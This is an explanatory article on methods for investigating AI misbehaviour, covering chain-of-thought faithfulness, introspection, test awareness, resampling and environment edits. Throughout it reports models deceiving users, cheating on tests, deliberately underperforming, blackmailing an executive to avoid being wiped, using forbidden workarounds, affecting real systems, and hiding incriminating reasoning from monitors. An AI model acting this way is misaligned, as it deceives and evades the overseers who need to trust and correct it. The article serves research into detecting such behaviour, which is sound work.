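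How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged the unauthorised information in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. This is partly reassuring, since investigators are usually looking for rule-breaking, but it suggests that a chain of thought is a poor guide to whether a model was deferring to someone else or to its own earlier answer. R1 wrote openly about being consistent with an earlier instance, but another model under the same influence might well not have mentioned it.

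These percentages also depend on how acknowledgements are judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, put the overall rate at 69.7%. A keyword search, backed by three other models for unclear cases, gave 82.6% for the same runs. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The method may also misidentify why a model switched answers. If a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, any small change to the prompt may change its answer, and the method would attribute the switch to the hint.

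*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it. The chain of thought would then include the argument that persuaded the model and omit only what prompted it to reconsider. So an omission is weak evidence that a model is hiding something, but it is still a problem for an investigator who wants to know what triggered the behaviour.

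Final answers omit far more than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although a model asked to pick one option has little reason to discuss its sources. Either way, an investigator who sees only a model's final messages will miss most of these influences.

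Invented reasons are harder to notice than missing ones because they look like explanations. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a source text they are supposed to follow. On sources that the paper classes as opposing, 65.1% of Claude's chains of thought argued that the source was misinformation before Claude departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without raising the matter. The paper warns that someone monitoring Claude's reasoning would see what looked like responsible thinking and, without the original instruction, would not notice that Claude had overridden it. Investigators should therefore read a chain of thought alongside the model's instructions.

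The paper calls Claude's pattern "rationalized override", but that label implies that Claude argued for its decision only after making it. Claude may instead have departed from the source because it judged the source to be false. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the model still gives the same answer, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. Young's review describes similar earlier work on Claude models, in which the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

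Investigators can also check a stated reason by testing what it predicts. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes changing the factors cited as decisive in the chain of thought and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For example, if Claude departs from a source because it thinks the source is false, Claude should stick to the source when it has good grounds to trust that source. The paper also proposes training models to pass such tests. This could make chains of thought more reliable, though a model might learn to be consistent only on the kinds of question used in training.

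The reasoning of recent models may reveal less to investigators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is, roughly, how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Even so, a clean chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong than one from Sol, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

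Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all.

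### Answering known questions and finding new ones

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A typical yes-or-no question is whether the agent tampered with a test. Even an incomplete chain of thought can be enough to answer it, because the monitor only needs some sign of the behaviour. But according to Young's review, Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if they omit key factors.

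Investigators also need to read the chain of thought to find questions they would not otherwise have thought to ask. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used this point to argue against the common view that losing readable reasoning would be fine as long as monitors kept working. Suppose a monitor could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about R1's deception. An investigator could ask whether R1 was protecting itself or had misread the instructions, and rule both out, but would still have to think of asking whether R1 was trying to be consistent with an earlier instance of itself.

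A patient investigator could make some progress with general questions, asking whether the cause lay in one of the files, then which file, until they found the note from the earlier instance. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. But the investigator has to describe the possibilities first, which is hardest for motives with no close human equivalent. Monitors also make mistakes. If a monitor wrongly answers yes 5% of the time, a list of 40 false explanations will produce about two false leads.

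Shah's argument is strong for unfamiliar failures but weaker for common ones, because a standard list of explanations will probably include the right one for a common failure. If only a classifier could interpret its models' reasoning, a developer might still catch bad actions, but its investigators would struggle to work out why the models took them.

### Asking the model why it acted

An alternative is to continue the conversation and ask the model why it acted as it did. This takes little effort, and the answer may contain a useful hypothesis. But the model may have no access to what caused its action, and may give the same explanation that any reader of the transcript would. Some systems also remove earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model has to explain its action without seeing it.

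Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models can report on their own internal states. A report counted as introspection only if it was accurate, it depended on the state it described, and the model reached it internally rather than by reading its own earlier output. To create a known state, the researchers recorded a model's activations when they asked it about a particular word and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then added the result to the model's activations in a separate conversation, where they told it that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

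Even at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the successes. When the researchers did not explain the set-up and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Someone investigating a real incident is closer to this second situation, because they don't know which internal state to ask about.

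In another experiment, the researchers forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. Claude seems to have consulted some internal trace of what it had been about to say, which is a real form of introspection, but its account of where the idea came from was false.

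Later work has found that models can describe their general character better than one might expect. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful in unrelated conversations. These models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did, and the ratings fell again after corrective training. Correlations between the self-ratings, the models' stated intentions and the harmfulness of their output ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. Vaugrante and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection, since the training may have produced a harmful character that also describes itself as harmful. Either way, a model's general character does not explain why it took a particular action.

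Models do much worse at saying what they would do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one twice. The models then did coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Gemini cheated in all 120 runs and Kimi in 83. Across all the models and levels of pressure, there was almost no correlation between stated willingness and cheating (0.08). The gap between what Gemini and Kimi said and what they did is better evidence than this correlation, because several models never stated any willingness to cheat, which left little variation to measure.

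Kimi also explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked the team to correct the test. So a model can be bad at predicting its own behavior and still describe it fairly afterwards. In the funding-email runs, however, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

A useful control is to give the same transcript to a different model and ask it the same question. If both models give the same explanation, the original model's answer adds little to what the transcript already shows. If the original model mentions something specific that the other did not, the investigator has a new hypothesis to test. Starting with an open question is better, because a model may agree with any suspicion the investigator suggests.

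### When the model thinks it is in a test

In practice settings, models often remark in their chains of thought that the scenario looks artificial. Singh and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, in which the model notices this but doesn't work out what the researchers want to measure, from evaluation awareness, in which it infers what the test is for and adjusts its behaviour. A model that has only noticed that a company seems fictional has no clear way to game the result.

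In fewer than 10% of runs in the funding-email experiments, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test. It disclosed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it had written this, so the team concluded that it was only aware of being in a simulation. They still excluded those runs from the analysis to be safe. The conclusion is reasonable but not certain. In one run Kimi called the situation "a test scenario about ethical decision-making in AI", which comes close to naming what the researchers were measuring. The disclosure rates would also be similar if Kimi had recognised the test in most runs but only occasionally written it down. Investigators can look for this unwritten recognition in a model's activations.

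Sometimes the model's view of the situation explains most of its behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences to play along with. If that is why a Gemini model cheats, it should cheat less when cheating would harm a real person. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles and is very hard to stop by prompting, but most of the cheating disappears when it plays against a human. That fits the puzzle explanation, although the model might also cheat less because it expects to be caught when playing a human.

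Gemini showed what Lindner and colleagues call reverse evaluation awareness in the runs where it misbehaved because it thought that was how to pass the test. Reverse awareness makes a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested, and so look safer than it is. If investigators remove the signs of a test and rerun the task, bad behaviour should become rarer in a model with reverse awareness and more common in one that had behaved well because of the test. Both patterns could occur in different runs of the same model and cancel out in the average, so investigators need to read the transcripts as well as count how often the model misbehaves.

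A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation also needs checking. Anthropic examined incidents in which its models affected real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The action was a mistake if the belief was sincere, and misalignment if the belief was only a convenient excuse. Anthropic calls the incident misalignment, but the tendency it describes, to disregard or misinterpret such evidence, could fit either explanation.

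The sentence "this is a simulation" would look the same in both transcripts. An investigator can learn more by checking whether the model overlooked each piece of contrary evidence or noticed it and explained it away. They can then rerun the task with an unmistakable notice that the system is real. A model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and would not knowingly harm a real system, should stop.

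## Resampling to find the steps that mattered

A long chain of thought may contain a dozen remarks that could explain a bad action, and an investigator can't tell by reading which of them made a difference. Resampling is a way to find out. The investigator restarts the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript and counts how often the bad action follows. To test a single sentence:

1. Cut the transcript just after the sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and record how each continuation ends.
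2. Cut it just before the sentence, so that the model has to write a new one, and generate another 100 continuations.
3. From the second set, discard the continuations in which the model wrote much the same sentence again.
4. Compare how often the bad action follows in the two sets.

The same procedure works for a whole turn of an agent's run, such as a tool call and its result.

### Measuring a sentence's importance

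Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turn this comparison into a single number, which they call counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S replaced) ‖ p(outcome | S kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each possible outcome contributes its probability with the sentence replaced, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability with the sentence kept. The divergence is the sum of these contributions, and it is zero if replacing the sentence leaves the probabilities unchanged. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

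Suppose an agent disables its monitor in 60% of the continuations that keep a sentence and in 20% of those that replace it. The difference is 40 percentage points, and the importance is:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.33 nats

Swapping the two distributions would give 0.38 nats, so investigators need to state which order they used. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference in percentage points is easier to understand and shows whether the sentence made the action more or less likely. The divergence is more useful when there are several possible outcomes, for example if the agent might disable the monitor, ask the engineer about it or leave it alone.

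Two sets of continuations will differ a little by chance even if the sentence has no effect. The divergence can't be negative, so these differences don't cancel out. With 100 continuations on each side and a yes-or-no outcome, a sentence that has no effect will score about 0.01 nats on average.

Chance is a bigger problem when an investigator scores every sentence and picks the highest. Singh and colleagues did this for two of DeepSeek R1's transcripts from the sabotaged evaluation, generating 50 continuations from before each sentence and 50 from after it. In the deceptive transcript, the top sentence was "However, the previous instance already did the tampering", which raised the rate of deception by 20.7 percentage points. But if the rate is near 50%, the difference in rates between two sets of 50 has a standard error of 10 points. Among several dozen sentences, the highest score would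 often reach 20 points even if none of them mattered. An investigator can check for this by generating new continuations for the top sentence alone.

Bogdan and colleagues tested their measure on a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten hard math problems. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero that doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In the correct transcript, the model was initially heading for 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. It rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first.

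An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence led to. Across the ten problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that carried out calculations, which often followed from an earlier plan. If the same is true of misconduct, the sentence that made it likely may come well before the first one that looks suspicious.

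To check the resampling results, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from using a given sentence while it processed later ones, and measured how much its predictions for the later text changed. The two methods agreed only loosely. Their average correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures only a sentence's direct effect on later ones, while resampling also includes its indirect effects through the sentences in between.

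### Why deleting a sentence can mislead

Deleting the sentence or replacing it by hand is simpler than resampling, but both methods can mislead. After a deletion, the model may write the same idea again a little later. For example, if an investigator deletes an agent's remark that the monitor will flag its next command, the agent may make the same remark two paragraphs on and then disable the monitor as before. The remark would look unimportant even if the agent would never have disabled the monitor without it. A handwritten replacement may be unlike anything the model would have written at that point, and the model may ignore it or reason its way back to its earlier plan.

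Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with restatement by resampling repeatedly. They replace the sentence and search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until the idea stops coming back. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes. They calculate its importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

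To insert an idea, researchers let the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and keep those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing, they compared these candidates with three kinds of foreign text: handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in a different context. The foreign sentences had little effect on how often the behaviour occurred. The model's own candidates had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of its own candidates. So a handwritten edit that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter.

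Singh and colleagues used repeated resampling to test whether R1 deceived people to be consistent with an earlier instance of itself. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence that relied on who had written the note about the tampering, they rejected it and made R1 write another. The rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This supports the hypothesis, but attributing the tampering to a developer had reduced the rate to 7.4%, so the written sentences account for only about a third of that effect. R1 may have been influenced by who wrote the note without mentioning it, or the language model that screened the sentences may have missed some.

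### Self-preservation and blackmail

The best-known use of these methods concerns a scenario from Anthropic researchers in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads in the company's emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. The obvious explanation is self-preservation, and the models' reasoning often seems to confirm it with statements like "My primary goal is survival."

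Macar and colleagues took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including R1. They sorted the sentences into types, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan and self-preservation, and resampled each sentence 100 times. Self-preservation statements were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the models' decisions. Their average importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which for a yes-or-no outcome near 50% would correspond to a difference of two to four percentage points. This is too small to distinguish from no effect with 100 continuations on each side. Inserting self-preservation statements also had almost no effect.

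Sentences that stated a plan mattered more, such as one proposing an email to Kyle that threatens to expose his affair. The difference appeared only after repeated resampling. When the researchers replaced each sentence just once, all the types of sentence seemed about equally important, presumably because the models later restated the removed content.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail. Their result is good evidence against treating such a statement as a confession. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation as a motive, because the emails about the wipe remain when the statement is removed, and a model could respond to that threat without writing that it wanted to survive. The influence of the planning sentences doesn't establish the motive either, since a plan to blackmail someone makes blackmail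 more likely whatever the reason for the plan.

The researchers call their result a null finding and acknowledge that a model's internal states may not match what it writes. They argue that a model usually has to write out its goals to reason about a complicated situation, so if writing about survival makes no difference, survival is probably not very relevant. But this situation may be too simple for that argument to apply. The emails contain both the threat and the leverage, and a model may be able to connect them without first writing about survival. A more direct test would be to change the emails, such as by removing the planned wipe, and see whether the blackmail stops.

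### Searching a long run

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence means more than 14,000 per transcript. An agent's run can be far longer, and each continuation may involve hours of work.

If one step made most of the difference, bisection can find it with far fewer continuations than testing every step. Programmers use the same method to find which code change introduced a bug. Suppose an agent leaked a password after 1,024 steps. It leaks the password in 10% of runs from the beginning, but in 90% of those restarted just before the leak. The investigator restarts it 20 times from step 512. If it usually leaks the password, the decisive step came earlier, and the investigator tests step 256 next; otherwise, the next test is at step 768. Ten rounds, using 200 continuations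 in total, narrow the search to one step. Another 100 from just before that step and 100 from just after it would confirm the result, bringing the total to 400. Testing every step with 100 continuations would take about 102,000.

The investigator also has to restore the agent's files to their state at each restart point, either from a snapshot or by replaying the agent's recorded actions up to that point.

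Bisection fails when the influence builds up gradually. If the rate climbs evenly from 10% to 90% over 1,024 steps, each step adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The search will still pick out a step, probably near where the rate passes 50%, but that step will have no more influence than any other. The final check should reveal this, because the rates just before and after the step will be about the same. Measuring such a small effect directly would take more than six million continuations in each condition.

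Macar and colleagues found this kind of gradual influence in a study of hints that a model used without mentioning. For each of 40 questions where a professor's supposed preference had a clear effect on a small reasoning model, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of that chain of thought, and let it finish 100 times. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less common with the hint.

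Bisection can also find one important step and miss others if the rate goes up and down, as it did in the binary-digits problem. It is safer to restart the model from perhaps 20 evenly spaced points and plot the rate at each. Fifty continuations from each point would require 1,000 in total, and the plot would show whether the rate jumped once, jumped several times or climbed steadily. The investigator could then use bisection within any sharp jump.

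If the influence is spread out, it may be better to study many runs lightly than one run in depth. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each résumé and each version of the applicant's name, they generated 500 chains of thought and restarted the model once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified, for example, pushed the model strongly towards rejection. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the names changed how often it made influential remarks like these. In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision.

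Resampling works less well when an action has several reasons and any one of them would be enough, since removing one leaves the others. This may be why Singh and colleagues found nothing promising when they briefly tried it on the funding-email runs, where Kimi K2.5 had several motives for telling investors about the surveillance.

### The secret-number runs

Resampling was more useful in the secret-number setting, where Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses at a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program replied "higher" or "lower", but 30% of these replies were false. Fifteen replies provide only about 2 of the 10 bits needed to identify the number, so an honest player will usually fail. The program's source code showed which file contained the answer, and Kimi cheated in 76.8% of runs.

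Kimi often wrote more than 300 paragraphs of reasoning before its first guess. When it considered cheating in that reasoning, it typically did so about 88% of the way through. It may have tried honest approaches until it ran out of ideas, or it may have been inclined to cheat earlier. To find out, the researchers measured how likely Kimi was, after each paragraph, to begin the next one with "But maybe we can cheat", a phrase it often used.

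The runs fell into two groups within the first ten paragraphs. In one group the probability of the phrase rose, often above one in 22,000, and in the other it dropped below one in 480 million. Both numbers are tiny because a paragraph can begin in many ways, but the first is more than 20,000 times the second. About 80% of the runs in the first group ended in cheating, compared with almost none in the second.

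Singh and colleagues then took one run from each group and restarted it at every tenth paragraph. Kimi kept cheating at a high rate wherever they restarted the first run, but in the second the rate had fallen to almost zero by paragraph 30. They also tried two kinds of opening paragraph, written to resemble Kimi's own. Kimi cheated in 65.3% of runs after one kind and 37.7% after the other, so the first paragraph makes a difference but does not decide the outcome. The sharper split by paragraph 30 is less certain, because they restarted only one run of each kind.

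Kimi could still have had a motive for cheating even if the first few paragraphs of a run, which are partly random, determine the rest. Chance affects everything a language model writes, but a motive can make cheating more or less likely. If Kimi's motive is to succeed where honest guessing would probably fail, it should cheat less when honest guessing becomes easier. It did cheat less when the researchers made the program's replies more reliable. When every reply was true, and an ordinary search was certain to find the number, Kimi cheated in only 8.1% of runs. Randomness in the opening paragraphs alone gives no reason to expect this drop.

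Kimi's reasoning before its first guess was about as long in honest runs as in runs where it cheated. This counts against, but doesn't rule out, the possibility that harder puzzles lead to more cheating just because Kimi thinks for longer and has more chances to come up with the idea.

A comparison with a newer model, Kimi K2.5, supports part of the objection. K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs of the same task, so the tendency to cheat depends on the model and not just on chance. But when the researchers restarted K2.5 after the first paragraph of one of those six runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. K2.5 rarely begins this way, but when it does, it cheats about as often as the older model. An investigator who saw only its low overall rate might wrongly conclude that it has no tendency to cheat. The researchers chose this opening from a run that ended in cheating, so other openings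 may have weaker effects.

The evidence therefore favours a motive that affects the odds of cheating, while the opening paragraphs influence whether Kimi acts on it in a particular run. The motive itself is less clear. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, Kimi still cheated in 56.5% of runs, so a desire to pass the test is probably not the whole explanation. But the new wording also made Kimi more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which could have encouraged cheating for a different reason.

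## Changing the prompt or environment to test a motive

In an environment intervention, the investigator changes the task, for example by editing the prompt, a file or a tool, then runs the model many times to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. This differs from resampling, which varies what the model writes while keeping the task the same.

One way investigators use interventions is to remove a suspected cause and measure the effect. Suppose an agent deletes a monitoring script in 60% of runs, but in only 10% after the investigator removes a comment that describes the script as temporary logging. The comment clearly made a large difference, but this doesn't establish the motive, because the comment may have misled the agent or merely given it an excuse.

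The other use is to test a prediction that only one hypothesis makes. In a case from *Model Incrimination*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker, a program that finds certain coding errors, to a software library. Many such errors already in the library stopped Kimi from saving its change in the usual way, and it sometimes used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing them. If Kimi wanted to avoid the work, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors, whereas if it had misread the rule against workarounds, the number of errors should make little difference. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which favours the first explanation.

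A prediction that comes true usually deserves more weight than one that fails, because a prediction can fail even when the hypothesis is right. The model may have missed the change or interpreted it differently from the investigator.

### The funding-email case

Singh and colleagues used both kinds of test to find out why Kimi K2.5 told investors that a company's main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this in 65% of runs of the original task. The table shows the results of editing the task.

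| Change to the task | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance content with routine material | 0% |
| Remove the ethical content, so that the product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| State that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Remove the sentence about an automated workflow with rarely reviewed logs | 51% |
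| Warn that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Warn that disclosure would probably put the company out of business | 57% |
| Remove several factors together and move the company to Sweden | about 3% |

The drop to 0% rules out some simple explanations, such as Kimi adding warnings to any funding email. When the researchers put good news in the legal review, Kimi used it to strengthen the pitch. But the drop doesn't show whether Kimi was responding to the ethical, legal or financial problems, because replacing the surveillance content removed all three at once.

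The edit aimed at ethics was narrower and had by far the largest effect of the edits aimed at a single motive. Ethical concern therefore mattered, but it was probably not the only reason, because disclosure continued at more than half its earlier rate. The fall to about 3% supports this, since disclosure became rare only when the researchers removed several factors.

The two warnings tested whether Kimi spoke up to protect the company. If that was its motive, it should have spoken up much less often when warned that disclosure could destroy the business. It didn't, and this wasn't because it missed the warning, which its reasoning often mentioned.

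Removing the sentence about the automated workflow made disclosure less common, but when the legal review contained only routine material, Kimi disclosed nothing with or without the sentence. The sentence seems to have been an enabling factor, since the lack of supervision appears to have encouraged Kimi to act only when it already had a concern.

The smaller effects are hard to rank. The formula for comparing two conditions gives about 460 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 56%. These figures don't justify concluding that the financial risk to investors mattered more than the law.

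### Who receives the email

The transcripts had suggested that Kimi wanted to protect investors and also that it objected to the surveillance itself. Only the first motive predicts that Kimi would disclose less to outsiders with no money at stake, so the researchers kept the surveillance content and changed the recipient.

Kimi disclosed in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a licensing regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. Kimi's motive therefore can't be an objection to the surveillance that is equally strong whoever is reading. A desire for public accountability is also less likely, since a reporter or regulator could do more than an investor to expose the company.

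Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was protecting recipients who might act on incomplete information. That fits the overall pattern, but changing the recipient changes more than the financial stake. The board has both money at stake and the authority to end the contract, so its high rate fits several motives. Giving an internal legal document to a reporter is a more serious breach of confidence than giving it to the board, so a model could hold back even if it cared a great deal about the people under surveillance. The company's clients are also less relevant to landlords.

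A cleaner test would keep the recipient's role fixed and vary only what they have at stake. For example, Kimi could write to an investor who is about to commit money, and then to the same investor after they have declined. If Kimi discloses to protect the recipient, it should disclose less often in the second case.

The recipient results are consistent with the large effect of the ethical edit. The surveillance may have given Kimi a reason to speak up, while the recipient affected whether Kimi thought it was appropriate for it to do so.

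### How Kimi's stated reasons compared

The researchers also made Kimi write a justification each time it changed the email. In the runs with disclosure, Kimi cited investor protection and legal compliance in nearly all its justifications, and ethical concerns in 84%. Removing the ethical content had roughly three times the effect of the legal or investor edits, even though ranking the motives by these counts would put ethics third.

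When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it gave a different order: human rights, legal compliance, honesty, investor protection and reducing risk. This order agrees better with the experiments. However, Kimi gave the same ranking when it read the transcript as an outsider, so its answer may come from its reading of the case and not from special knowledge of why it acted.

In another test, the researchers took 70 runs in which Kimi had disclosed and asked it what about the investor had made it want to disclose. The options were protecting the recipient, holding the company to account, and some other reason. Kimi chose protection all 70 times. The experiments with different recipients are better evidence, because this question assumed that the investor mattered and offered only two specific answers.

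The justifications also showed that the ethical edit changed what Kimi was thinking about in roughly the intended way. After the edit, they no longer mentioned human rights, and the share citing ethical concerns fell from 84% to 26%. Because some ethical concern was still present, the researchers can't attribute all of the remaining 35% to other motives.

### Factors that matter only in combination

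A factor may appear to have no effect because another factor is enough to produce the behaviour on its own. In the original funding-email task, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers, the move still reduced disclosure by only 5 points.

The country mattered much more once they also removed a line in the legal review stating that the company had described its client to investors only vaguely, as "regional security services". The table shows the disclosure rate with and without this line, after the other triggers were removed.

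| | Line about the vague description kept | Line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the line alone had no effect on disclosure, and moving the company alone had little, but doing both nearly eliminated it. Either the country or the misleading description seems to have been enough to keep Kimi disclosing in some runs, so an investigator who changed one thing at a time would have dismissed both.

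The size of such an interaction is the difference between the two effects of moving the company:

(19 − 3) − (18 − 13) = 11 percentage points

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the random error of all four rates. With 100 runs per cell, its standard error would be about 7 percentage points, and an investigator would need nearly 290 runs per cell for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size. Fewer than 60 runs per condition are enough to distinguish 19% from 3%. So an investigator could be fairly confident that the country can matter but still unsure how much its effect depends on the other line.

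Researchers can control for this confound by testing each factor both with the others present and with them removed. The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so six factors that can each be present or absent give 64 versions of the task, or 6,400 runs at 100 runs each. Removing all the factors and adding them back one at a time takes fewer runs and finds any factor that is enough by itself to produce the behavior, but it misses factors that only strengthen others, such as the sentence about the automated workflow.

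*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming in AI agents, varies factors systematically. It uses the same language model to simulate the tools in every condition, so the choice of simulator can't explain differences between conditions. It also separately examines what leads agents to scheme voluntarily and what enables them to succeed when given guidance, since a factor could affect one but not the other.

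### Incomplete removal and side effects

An edit can also fail to remove what it was meant to remove. DeepSeek R1 had deliberately failed an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs, apparently because it thought the user wanted a low score. Singh and colleagues added a sentence telling R1 that the purpose was to measure its maximum ability, but it still failed deliberately in 50 of 143 runs, or about 35%. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained less than half of the behaviour.

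R1's reasoning showed that it had often read the new sentence and then found reasons to discount it, giving more weight to the document's statement that a high score would lead to unlearning. The researchers therefore tried two more thorough changes. In one, they removed a sentence about deciding whether R1 could be deployed, marked the document's section on consequences as a comment for developers, and made the document longer. In the other, they moved the consequences into a list of deleted text, indicating that the consequences still applied but that the user hadn't meant the model to see them. Together, these changes reduced deliberate failure to 4.2%. The same approach reduced it from 31.6% to zero in OpenAI's o3.

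As a control, investigators can check whether the edit changed the model's understanding before they interpret its effect on behaviour. They can read the reasoning from the new runs, or stop some runs early and ask the model what the user wants. If the model's understanding hasn't changed, an unchanged rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

This case also shows how hard it is to avoid side effects, where an edit changes something else that matters. Removing the sentence about deployment made the user's wishes clearer but also made deployment less prominent. A model that wanted to be deployed might fail less often for that reason. The list of deleted text is a better test because the consequences still apply. Even so, R1 argued its way around the plain instruction, which looks more like deployment-seeking than confusion. Anyone who concludes that confusion explains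 nearly everything has to account for this.

Cheating dropped when Singh and colleagues presented the secret-number task as a casual game. But the new wording also led Kimi K2 Thinking to look for a hidden trick, which probably increased cheating, so the measured drop may understate how much the test framing mattered.

Sometimes an edit's side effect is visible only because two versions of the edit give different results. The researchers built another funding scenario, in which the surveillance helped a government relocate people to make room for infrastructure. Adding a legal assessment that cited specific laws reduced disclosure from 62% to 46%, while a vague statement that everything was lawful reduced it to 33%. The researchers don't know why the specific assessment had less effect, since one would expect it to be more convincing. At least one version must have changed something besides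 Kimi's belief about the law.

Investigators can expose such problems by making the same change in several unrelated ways. If different wordings and different files all move the behaviour in the same direction, a shared side effect is less likely to be the cause. They should also try a placebo, an edit of similar length and position that is irrelevant to the hypothesis. If the placebo has as much effect as the real edit, the behaviour is probably sensitive to any change in the text.

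### DeepSeek R1 and its earlier self

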